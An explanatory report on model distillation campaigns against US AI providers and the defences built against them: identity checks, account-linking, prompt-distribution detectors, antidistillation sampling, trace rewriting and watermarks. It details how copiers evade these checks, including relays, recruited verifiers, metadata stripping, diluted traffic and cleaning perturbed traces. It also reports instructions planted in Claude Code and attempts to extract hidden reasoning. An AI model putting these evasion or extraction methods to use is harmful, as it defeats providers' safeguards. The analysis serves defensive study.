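In June 2024, OpenAI warned API users in unsupported countries that it would block their traffic from 9 July. Developers in China had been using the API anyway, some of them through relays abroad. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through its Azure cloud service. A regional block checks which country a request's IP address is in, so it stops a developer in Shanghai who connects directly but not one whose requests pass through a server in Tokyo.

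In April 2025, OpenAI began asking some organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API to submit a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A relay does not get around this check. Verifying 1,000 organisations within 90 days would require IDs from 1,000 people, whereas unverified accounts need only email addresses, phone numbers and ways to pay.

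In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to cover ownership as well as location. It excluded any company more than 50 percent owned by firms based in an unsupported region, wherever the company itself operated, and gave distillation as one of its reasons. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore lost access, even though its address and payment card were in a supported country. The rule works only if Anthropic can find out who owns a customer.

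Anthropic also closes individual accounts that it suspects are controlled by people in China. Users there often report sudden suspensions even when they use foreign phone numbers and payment methods, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. By mid-2026, Chinese customers of American AI services also faced live biometric checks, Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

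These checks screen customers by who they are. A rival laboratory or a brand tracker in a supported country would pass them all under its real name.

### Subscriptions as a source of cheap answers

API customers pay by the token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. A subscriber who uses the full allowance may get far more computing than the same money would buy through the API, which makes subscriptions attractive to resellers. When Anthropic announced weekly limits for its paid subscribers in July 2025, it blamed account sharing and resale as well as customers who ran its coding program continuously. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers.

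Suppose a $200 subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 through the API. A reseller who splits it among several clients at 80 percent below the API price takes in $400 and keeps $200. If the provider halves the allowance, the reseller takes in only $200 at the same discount and makes no profit. A laboratory that uses the whole subscription to copy the model still gets $1,000 worth of answers for $200, so the cap hurts the reseller more.

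In January 2026, Anthropic blocked outside programs that imitated Claude Code, its coding program, to run on a Claude subscription. The company said they produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends. The block annoyed honest programmers who preferred other tools. Someone trying to copy the model could still automate Claude Code itself or pay for the API.

### The disclosures of February 2026

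Three companies described copying campaigns within two weeks of one another. In a threat report, Google described more than 100,000 prompts meant to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning, but did not name the people behind them. In a memo to the House committee on competition with China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek's employees of getting around its regional restrictions through relays that hid where requests came from, but gave no total for the traffic. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) later listed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, all based in China, as the companies accused by OpenAI and Anthropic.

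Anthropic gave the most detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and divided them among the three firms:

| Firm | Exchanges | Skills it sought | What led Anthropic to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive ones | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
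| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1 percent. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

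Anthropic said it was highly confident in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. It described its evidence but didn't publish the records, so outsiders can't check the evidence. Metadata that identifies a named researcher would be strong evidence. The switch to a new model within a day is weaker evidence, because many honest developers also try new models as soon as they come out.

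### Twenty-six exchanges a day

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account, which an office worker who relies on a chatbot might reach in a few months. Use varied widely between accounts, however. Anthropic attributed "hundreds" of accounts to Moonshot, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

In a letter of 10 June 2026 to two US senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The operators were after Claude's abilities in software engineering and agentic reasoning (carrying out long tasks with tools), according to The Next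 Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

The campaign lasted 45 days, counting both end dates:

28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

Each account averaged about one exchange an hour. To halve the campaign, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to 13 exchanges a day, which an ordinary user can reach in an afternoon. If Anthropic closed accounts so fast that each lasted only three days, the average rises to 384 a day, or 16 an hour, still well within what a busy programmer might need.

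At the limit of 60 requests a minute used in earlier examples, eight accounts could have sent all 28.8 million requests in the same 45 days. Token limits probably raised that minimum, but most of the 25,000 accounts must have served another purpose. They kept each account's traffic unremarkable and left the operators with thousands of others whenever Anthropic closed a few.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Freifeld, and had no comment for The Edge Singapore. DeepSeek had answered an older accusation in September 2025, in material accompanying its *Nature* paper on R1. It denied deliberately including OpenAI's outputs in the data for the underlying model, but acknowledged that the web pages it had collected contained many answers by OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2026, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to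 build its new model, Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled US models. It argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

### The resale market

Anthropic described the networks of false accounts as commercial proxy services that laboratories use to reach Claude. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, spread across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. Anthropic called this design a "hydra cluster" because a new account replaces each one the company bans.

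Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks Anthropic misread what it had found. Writing for ChinaTalk in May 2026, she described a much larger market, whose customers include laboratories but which would exist without them. Transfer stations sell Chinese developers access for as little as 10 percent of the official price, and they advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao.

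Uren's summary of her research describes how the trade gets past each check. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, while others provide foreign phone numbers for text-message codes or let Chinese customers pay through local payment systems. Intermediaries forge identity documents, and when forgeries fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete the verification in person. The account is then registered to a real person in a permitted country, so a better document scanner won't catch it.

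Resellers keep prices low by using up free sign-up credits and dividing one subscription among many clients. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* also lists stolen credentials as a source of the low prices. Some resellers cheat their clients by charging for Claude but sending the prompt to a cheaper model.

Resellers also sell their clients' prompts and Claude's answers to companies that train models. A laboratory that buys these logs never contacts Anthropic. The prompts come from students, professors and programmers doing real work, much like the ShareGPT conversations that the Vicuna team used. If a reseller secretly substitutes a cheaper model, the buyer gets that model's answers labelled as Claude's.

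Uren expects governments to have little effect on such a profitable market. He says the US export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 probably would have prevented distillation, but only because they kept everyone else from using the models too. He says penalties for particular companies seem more promising, though they depend on how far the US government is willing to strain trade relations with China.

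### Finding accounts that belong together

If each account looks harmless, a provider has to find out which ones have the same operator. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of use.

The simplest way to link accounts is by payment card. Two hundred accounts that pay with the same card are probably related. But a university or consultancy may also use one card for hundreds of employees, and a reseller can avoid the link by buying prepaid cards.

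Timing can link accounts that share no payment details. Suppose two accounts are each active for one minute in ten, or 144 minutes a day. If they are unrelated and their activity is random, both will be active in the same minute about 14 times a day. If they coincide 120 times, one program is probably running both. Anthropic thought that DeepSeek was using load balancing, in which a program spreads requests across accounts so that none carries too much. This evens out the volume, but the accounts still start and stop together. The comparison has to allow for office hours and time zones, which also make unrelated accounts active at the same time.

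Metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as the network address and the software that sent it. It may point to an employer or even a person, as it did in Anthropic's attributions. Resellers and large operators have learned to remove it before a request reaches the provider.

The structure of the prompts is harder to hide, because a copier who wants 100,000 programming examples will usually generate them from templates, changing the task but keeping the instructions around it. A provider can group prompts that differ only in the task and count the accounts that sent them. But a company whose employees all use the same approved prompt would produce a similar group.

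None of these signals is conclusive, but they fail in different ways, so a group of accounts that shares all four deserves more suspicion than one that shares only a card. If a network divides its requests between Anthropic's API and two cloud platforms, each company sees only part of the pattern, so Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other laboratories. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which its fraudulent customers had exploited most.

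### Testing a window of traffic

Liu and colleagues turned the comparison of prompts into a statistical test. Their detector examines a window of 1,500 prompts at a time, from one account or many:

1. A small language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. The detector compares the window with a sample of past benign prompts of the same size and calculates a score, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It does this for 20 samples and averages the scores.
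3. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by comparing benign samples with each other 1,000 times and taking the value that 95 percent of the scores stayed below.

The provider needs no examples of extraction to set this up. The score, strictly the square of the MMD, is

average similarity within the sample + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

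If the window is ordinary, all three averages are about the same, say 0.30, and the score is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If a copier's prompts resemble one another more (0.50) and ordinary prompts less (0.25), the score is 0.30 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.30.

The researchers measured a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent, though a threshold at the 95th percentile should produce about 5 percent. This is probably because an average over 20 samples varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

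Extraction prompts become much harder to detect when a window also contains ordinary ones. If extraction prompts make up a fraction ρ of the window, the expected score falls to ρ² times its full value. The score is therefore a quarter of its full value when half the prompts are for extraction, and one four-hundredth when a twentieth are. The middle column below continues the example, and the last column gives the researchers' results, averaged over 14 pairings of extraction and normal prompts.

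| Extraction prompts in the window | Expected score in the example | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.075 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.019 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.003 | 93.7% |
| 5% | 0.00075 | 59.0% |

Large windows help because random variation shrinks as the number of prompts grows. In a test on five of the pairings, where 5 percent of prompts were extraction prompts, the detector caught 74.4 percent of 1,500-prompt windows but only 1.2 percent of 100-prompt windows.

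An account that sends only extraction prompts, at the Alibaba campaign's rate of 26 a day, fills a window of 100 prompts in four days, and windows of that size caught nearly all pure extraction traffic. If the account also carries 234 requests a day for a reseller's other clients, extraction makes up a tenth of its traffic, and a window of 100 prompts would catch it only 4.8 percent of the time. The provider would have to wait six days for a window of 1,500, and by then the operator may have moved to another account. Testing all customers' traffic together would not help either, because the entire Alibaba campaign would have made up about 0.6 percent of the traffic at a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day. The test is therefore most useful when the provider links accounts first and then examines each group's prompts together.

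Copiers can also choose prompts that look more ordinary. Liu and colleagues tried this with a model that judges film reviews. Detection fell from 84 to 70 percent when extraction prompts made up 5 percent of the window, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4 to 67.4 percent. When extraction prompts made up 10 percent or more, the detector still caught all of them. The researchers tried only two such methods and warned that a more determined copier could do better.

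The detector also relies on benign past traffic as reference data, and a provider can't be sure that traffic was benign if a slow campaign has been running for months. With 1 percent of extraction prompts mixed into the reference data, detection at the 5 percent share fell by about half, to 31 percent. With 5 percent mixed in, the detector wrongly flagged 62.7 percent of benign windows.

The false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent is probably optimistic for a real service. The researchers drew their benign windows at random from the same pool as the reference data, so the two looked alike. Real customers specialise, and a hospital's account that asks about medicine all day will legitimately differ from the general traffic. That may be why a similar test raised many more false alarms when Khilar ran it on weekly groups of real users. The extraction prompts were also easier to detect than those in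 the reported campaigns, since many were medical questions or text taken from Wikipedia. Requests for help with code look much more like what paying customers send than these prompts do.

### Ten million accounts and a very good detector

False alarms cause even more trouble here than with browser checks if false accounts are rarer than bots. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them false and 9,975,000 genuine. A detector that catches 95 percent of the false accounts would find 23,750 and miss 1,250.

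| False-positive rate | False accounts flagged | Genuine accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23,750 | 9,975 | 70% |
| 1% | 23,750 | 99,750 | 19% |

If a company closed every flagged account, four in five closures would cut off genuine customers at the higher rate, and nearly a third would at the lower rate.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's. If a second test with the same error rates examined the accounts flagged at the 1 percent rate, it would flag about 22,560 false accounts and 1,000 genuine ones, so 96 percent of those it flagged would be false. In practice, the errors overlap. A legitimate research group that runs the same benchmark from 20 accounts on one university card will look suspicious for its payments, its timing and its prompts. The provider can also ask a flagged customer for identification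 before closing the account. A copier would then have to forge another document or recruit another person.

At 26 exchanges a day each, the 1,250 missed accounts could still collect about 1.5 million answers in 45 days. That is far more than the 1,000 answers Muennighoff and colleagues used to improve a model substantially.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. The agencies traced the campaigns to at least late 2024 and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

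The agencies say the companies send requests through the providers' own APIs, through cloud platforms, and through aggregators, which sell many companies' models through one interface. If a provider blocks one route, the system automatically switches to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that central software chooses among these routes partly by price and removes identifying metadata from the requests. According to the same article, StepFun spread its requests over a pool of employees' accounts. The agencies also accused MiniMax of using Claude Code for its own programming and of planting instructions meant to make the program identify as a MiniMax product.

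The details about DeepSeek don't fit together. The agencies list 12 models that it distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They date R1 to early 2025, and DeepSeek released it on 20 January. Most of the listed models came out later:

| Models on the agencies' list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
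| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The remaining two, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", match no OpenAI product exactly and may be GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025. DeepSeek updated both R1 and V3 during 2025, so answers from later models could have gone into later versions. That would explain why the list includes Claude 3.7, but not the three models from August and September, which did not exist in mid-2025. Either the agencies' dates or their list must be wrong. The mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which American models contributed to which DeepSeek models, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek avoided American models.

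The list for Moonshot has a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download without a false account and distil under its permissive licence.

The agencies also say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that this is an inference and that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* likewise describes the practice as tacitly encouraged, rather than ordered, by political leaders.

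The agencies asked AI companies to watch for heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, and for single accounts with the throughput of a large business. The first sign helps to detect resellers and shared subscriptions, but neither would have revealed much about accounts that averaged 26 exchanges a day. The agencies also called for comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which is more useful against such accounts because it would connect the parts of a campaign split among them. SecureWorld points out that the agencies did not specify who should organise the exchange or what legal protection the participants would have. The companies would be sharing information about customers with their competitors, and a mistaken suspicion at one could lead several to cut off a customer.

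The agencies also recommended giving suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them. SecureWorld observes that honest customers with heavy workloads may now wonder whether they are getting altered answers too.

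## Altering or marking answers so that copies fail or can be traced, 2025 and 2026

A provider can withhold log-probabilities and reasoning traces, but it has to send paying customers an answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter that answer, either through output perturbation, which is meant to harm a model trained on it, or through a watermark, which is meant to make such a model detectable. A provider could apply either method to all its traffic without first identifying copiers' accounts, but honest customers would also get altered answers.

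### Choosing tokens that harm a student

In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed the method that most later studies test. A language model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. Antidistillation sampling shifts these probabilities towards tokens that would make a student model worse if it trained on them.

The provider can't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. In principle, it could train the proxy on each candidate token and measure the damage, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the choice comes up again at every step. The researchers found a shortcut:

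1. The provider works out once, in advance, which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on a set of problems. It saves a second, damaged copy of the proxy, moved a small step ε in that direction.
2. At each step of an answer, both copies compute a log-probability for every candidate token. The difference between them, divided by ε, is the token's harm score, Δ.
3. The provider adds λΔ to the teacher's own log-probability for each token and picks from the adjusted distribution.

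The shortcut works because the relation is symmetrical for small changes. If damaging the proxy makes it favour a token, then training the proxy to favour that token damages it. In symbols, the chance of picking token x is proportional to

exp( log p(x) / τ + λΔ(x) )

where p is the teacher's probability, τ is the temperature (higher values make the choice more random) and λ sets the strength of the defence. With λ at zero, the model samples as usual.

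In one of the researchers' sample answers, the teacher solved a problem about Betty, who is saving for a wallet, and concluded that "Stingy Betty" needed $5 more. Suppose the teacher was choosing the first word of that sentence from three candidates, with τ = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Change in the proxy's log-probability | Harm score Δ | Probability at λ = 0.1 | Probability at λ = 0.2 |
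|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | 60% | −0.05 | −5 | 38.9% | 17.5% |
| She | 30% | 0 | 0 | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| Stingy | 10% | +0.10 | +10 | 29.0% | 58.7% |

At λ = 0.1, the weight of "Stingy" rises from 0.10 to 0.10 × e¹ = 0.27, while that of "Betty" falls to 0.36. At λ = 0.2, "Stingy" becomes the most likely word. The method has much less effect when the teacher model gives one word nearly all the probability. If "Betty" had started at 98 percent and the others at 1 percent each, "Stingy" would have reached only 4.3 percent at λ = 0.1. This helps explain how an answer can contain strange words and still get the arithmetic right.

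The teacher in the experiments was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy came from Alibaba's Qwen family and the student from Meta's Llama family, so the harm carried over to a student of a different design. For comparison, the researchers also spoiled the traces by raising the temperature. To push the student below its accuracy before any copying, they had to let the teacher's accuracy drop to 20 percent, whereas with antidistillation sampling the teacher could still score 70 percent.

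A reader would still notice the difference. At a setting where the teacher scored 71 percent, its answer to a problem about a painter's sales began by repeating the word "fiber" and apologising that it could only provide XML-RPC requests, before solving the problem correctly. At a setting where it scored 28 percent, much of a trace was gibberish in several languages. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should judge a defence by the fluency and usability of the text as well as the teacher's accuracy. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues alter only a few influential parts of each trace, which makes the changes harder to spot.

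### Rewriting the reasoning

Fang and colleagues describe DOGe ("defensive output generation"), another method from 2025, in which the provider retrains the teacher's last layer so that its probabilities move away from those of a proxy student. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, object that the provider can't adjust the strength of the defence without retraining, and that the text sometimes sounds unnatural.

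Their own method doesn't change the teacher model. A second model rewrites each reasoning trace before the customer sees it, keeping the answer correct but making the reasoning bad to learn from. To find good instructions for this rewriting, the researchers had another model propose candidates, trained proxy students on the resulting traces, and gave that model the scores so it could propose better ones.

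The best instruction cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 percent, to below 20 percent on two sets of mathematics problems. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 percent on the easier set and 22 percent on the harder one because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriting model was much larger, with about 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion. A company protecting its best model has no stronger one to correct it, and it would have to pay for a second model to process every answer.

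Rewording alone does not have this effect. Jiang tested nine settings of simpler defences, using a teacher with 14 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. The student solved 67.8 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems after training on the teacher's original answers, and 69.4 percent after training on answers that another model had paraphrased as freely as it could.

Jiang also replaced 5, 15 or 30 percent of the answers with plausible wrong ones. At 30 percent, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its mathematics and programming scores fell little if at all. Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, cutting the mathematics score to 31.4 percent, but it did not protect programming skill, probably because a program shows how it solves the problem. The copier in these tests asked each question once and trained on every answer,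 so a more careful one would probably do at least as well.

### Altering the scores

Fang and colleagues deal with services that return logits. Consider the phrases "The capital of France is" and "She took the train from London to". The likeliest next word may be "Paris" in both cases, but the runners-up will differ, and a student can learn from them. The researchers measure this extra information as

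I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y)

where X is the text so far, Z the logits and Y the correct next token. The left side is how much the logits reveal about the text beyond the correct next token. If the logits only named that token, it would be zero.

The provider multiplies the logits by a matrix before returning them. It trains the matrix to keep the correct token's score high while turning a proxy student's updates away from their original direction. By the end of training, the original and altered updates were about 102 degrees apart, so the altered logits pushed the proxy slightly backwards.

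On 500 hard mathematics problems, the teacher's accuracy fell from 53.8 to 50.4 percent. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 49.4 percent when trained only on the correct solutions, 50.8 percent when also given the original logits, and 44.0 percent when given the altered logits instead. A copier who noticed the drop could discard the logits and train only on the solutions, which would bring the student back to 49.4 percent. The method also applies to few services, since most providers no longer return even a few log-probabilities.

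### What a copier can undo

Libon and colleagues repeated the antidistillation experiment with the same teacher, proxy and student, but gave the copier more freedom. They varied its query budget (total calls) and what the interface let it send, but kept its data budget at 5,231 distinct school mathematics problems. In the original test, the copier sent each problem once, received only text, and trained on that text without cleaning it.

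The researchers concentrated on five strengths at which the teacher still solved at least 70 percent of the problems. At the strongest, the student lost about 40 percent of accuracy and the teacher about 20 percent, which left the student worse than before it had copied anything. Small changes on the copier's side undid most of this:

| What the copier did | Calls | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|
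| Trained on the answers as they came | 5,231 | Lost about 40% at the strongest setting |
| Deleted repeated passages first | 5,231 | Gained from copying at all five strengths |
| Also sent problems again after wrong answers | 10,462 | Almost full recovery at the three weakest strengths |
| Also made every reply begin with "First" | Up to 20,924 | Almost full recovery at all five strengths |

Deleting repetitions helps the copier because the altered model often repeats itself. One answer, about a man who walks his dog, reached the correct total and then printed "xD" line after line. A copier can remove such passages without knowing anything about the defence. The researchers also had a commercial model pick out the tokens that looked like noise. After that, the student lost only about as much accuracy as the teacher, so the defence harmed the provider's own product about as much as the copy.

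At 60 requests a minute, the rate used in earlier examples, doubling the number of calls from 5,231 to 10,462 increases the time only from about 87 minutes to just under three hours. Resending requires the copier to recognise a wrong answer, which is easy for mathematics problems with known solutions or programs with tests but hard for essays. When the total stayed at 5,231 calls, resending some problems meant skipping others, and the copier gained very little.

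The last row of the table depends on prefill, so it applies only to services that still offer it. A fixed first word makes the teacher more certain about the words that follow, and antidistillation sampling has little effect where the teacher is certain.

Libon and colleagues also argue that a provider can't assume a copier has a small query budget, because the defence itself makes honest customers ask again. If each attempt had an independent 70 percent chance of being right, a customer would need an average of 1.43 attempts to get a correct answer, compared with 1.11 at 90 percent. Real customers would need more, since some problems fail repeatedly. When the researchers gave the copier only as many calls as such a customer would make, the student model recovered almost completely at the defence's higher strengths.

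They point to similar findings in *The Distillation Game* (2026), by Allouah and colleagues. The student model in that paper estimates how much it can learn from each trace and gives more weight to the traces it can learn more from. Antidistillation defences were much less effective against this student than against one that weights all traces equally.

A copier may also keep training the student after copying. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 percent. All three hurt the student at first. After reinforcement learning, students trained on traces from the two milder settings did almost as well as one trained on unaltered traces, and better than one that had skipped copying. Only the strongest setting did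 lasting damage, but it left the teacher hardly worth copying. Each student had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that rival laboratories train.

Trace rewriting has held up better so far, but it has been tested against fewer countermeasures. Ma and colleagues tried paraphrasing the rewritten traces and, separately, giving more weight to the most informative steps. Both made the student model perform even worse. Ma and colleagues did not test further reinforcement learning.

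### How a watermark reaches the student

A common type of watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to mark part of the vocabulary at each step, then slightly raises the logits of the marked tokens. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a version that marks a quarter of the tokens and adds 2 to their logits. With this change, a model choosing between two equally likely tokens, only one of them marked, picks the marked one 88 percent of the time.

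A reader can't see the pattern, but a student model that imitates the text may pick up a faint preference for the same tokens. To check a suspect model, the provider asks it questions and counts the marked tokens in its answers. In 1,000 tokens from an unrelated model, the provider would expect about 250 marked tokens, give or take 14. Chance alone would produce 300 or more in less than one in 5,000 tests, provided that the tokens were independent and that marked tokens made up a quarter of an unrelated model's output.

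Ma and colleagues use a different mark, which teaches the student a secret association. The rewriting model inserts a short statement of the form "trigger = target" into one trace in ten. The provider later gives the suspect model the trigger and looks for the target in its reply. The table shows the share of trials in which this test and a statistical watermark test each recognised a student trained on marked traces.

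| Student | Inserted statement, 5 questions | Inserted statement, 20 questions | Statistical watermark, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 98% | 100% | 88% |

Testing for the inserted statement produced no false alarms with five questions, but with 20 it wrongly flagged one of the three models in 2 percent of trials. The statistical watermark reduced the teacher's accuracy from 88.8 to 71.2 percent. The inserted statements survived paraphrasing and filtering, both of which made the students worse at mathematics. But the copiers in these tests didn't know the wording of the mark, and people who compare their answers may notice a statement that appears in a tenth of all traces.

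A reliable match would be good evidence that marked text had reached the student model, but it would not show how the text got there. The developer might have run thousands of false accounts, bought a reseller's logs, downloaded conversations that users had published, or collected web pages that quoted the teacher model. DeepSeek gave this last explanation for the OpenAI answers in its training data. The mark might also have come through an intermediate model trained on the teacher's answers. A match also doesn't measure how much of the student's skill came from the teacher. Because only the provider holds the key, others have to trust its test or find an independent examiner.

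The absence of a mark proves even less, since a copier may have removed it or mixed the marked answers with enough other data to make it undetectable. As with earlier watermarks, the provider can't test a model that its developer keeps private.

### Ten defences under the same conditions

Most of these methods did well in their inventors' own tests, but those tests differed in models, data and number of queries. In October 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested six ways of copying a model and ten defences in one benchmark. The defence tests used a Qwen teacher model with 72 billion parameters, a student with 7 billion, and a limit of 1,000 queries for the copier.

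They tested the defences against three ways of copying. In direct imitation, the student trains on the teacher's answers to a fixed set of prompts, most of them from real users. In the follow-up method, the copier starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and the teacher's replies. In preference training, the student learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The table gives the student's average accuracy on six sets of test questions.

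| How the copier trained the student | Unaltered answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imitation | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| Follow-up questions | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Preference training | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and two of the nine combinations slightly raised the student's score. Trace rewriting was the only defence that lowered all three scores, but each fell by less than one point, far below the 61.3 percent that its inventors reported. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the defences, because the students may have learnt little that a defence could take away. In a related test with other models, a student that imitated 100 answers scored 60.7 percent, and one that imitated 10,000 scored 60.5 percent. The prompts also covered general knowledge and conversation,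 whereas the inventors had focused on long mathematical reasoning.

The tracing methods did worse. The researchers tested for the watermark described above in a student trained on marked answers to follow-up questions, and the test put the odds that chance was responsible at about 1 in 40 million. A student trained the same way on unmarked answers produced almost exactly the same figure, so a provider that had tested only the first student would have mistaken the result for proof. With preference training, the test found stronger evidence of the watermark in the unmarked student than in the marked one.

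Another method, DuFFin, checks how often a suspect model agrees with the teacher on 508 multiple-choice questions, without altering the teacher's answers. The three copies agreed with the teacher on 25 to 47 percent of the questions. The highest agreement, 71 percent, came from a model that the researchers had not trained on the teacher's answers, though it belonged to the same Qwen family. The test ranked copies below unrelated models more often than above them.

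The benchmark also included three detectors that examine batches of 50 prompts. One, described earlier, compares prompts by meaning. Shuze Liu led the work on both that detector and this benchmark. Another, PRADA, measures the distances between a client's queries.

| Detector | Caught direct imitation | Caught follow-up questions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison by meaning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
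| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT, a similarity test | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The false-alarm rates come from only four ordinary batches, so PRADA's 25 percent is one false alarm. Comparing the two middle columns is more informative. Template-generated questions stood out clearly, while prompts drawn mostly from real conversations looked like ordinary traffic. A copier who buys a reseller's logs already has prompts from real conversations.

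### What honest customers would receive

Perturbation does little to stop scraping. A company that tracks brands collects the product recommendations a chatbot gives, and muddling the reasoning trace doesn't change those recommendations. If the provider altered the recommendations themselves, the company's reports would be wrong, but shoppers would also get wrong advice.

The harm to API customers depends on how many of them receive altered answers. If a provider gave everyone wrong answers at Jiang's highest rate, three in ten replies would be deliberately false. Javaheri and colleagues consider antidistillation sampling impractical. They think even a 10 percent loss in the teacher model's performance would probably be too much for a commercial service, because customers would move to a competitor.

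A provider could alter answers only for accounts it suspects, as the US agencies recommended in September 2026. That protects most customers but makes each false alarm worse. In the earlier example of a detector with a 1 percent false-positive rate, about four in five flagged accounts belonged to genuine customers. A customer can complain if the provider closes their account, but may rely on worse answers without knowing they were altered. For example, a bank comparing several models on a standard test could reject the best one because the provider mistook the test traffic for copying and altered the answers.

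Providers have been cautious in what they use. OpenAI and Anthropic summarise reasoning traces, which Libon and colleagues count as a form of output perturbation. They also cite a March 2026 blog post by Kim about leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the post, Anthropic's API could silently add fake tool definitions to the model's instructions in Claude Code sessions. Tool definitions normally tell the model which actions it can take, such as opening a file or running a command. A student model trained on recorded sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist, while a programmer using Claude Code would probably never see the additions. Leaked code can show that Anthropic built the feature, but not how often it ran or whether it degraded any copied model.

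## Attempts to extract hidden reasoning and the new defences, July to December 2026

A summary protects a reasoning trace only as long as nobody can get the full trace out of the model. Late in one of the copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. In another, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which yields plausible reasoning but not necessarily the hidden text. In July, a large group of users tried to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

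### The July campaign against OpenAI

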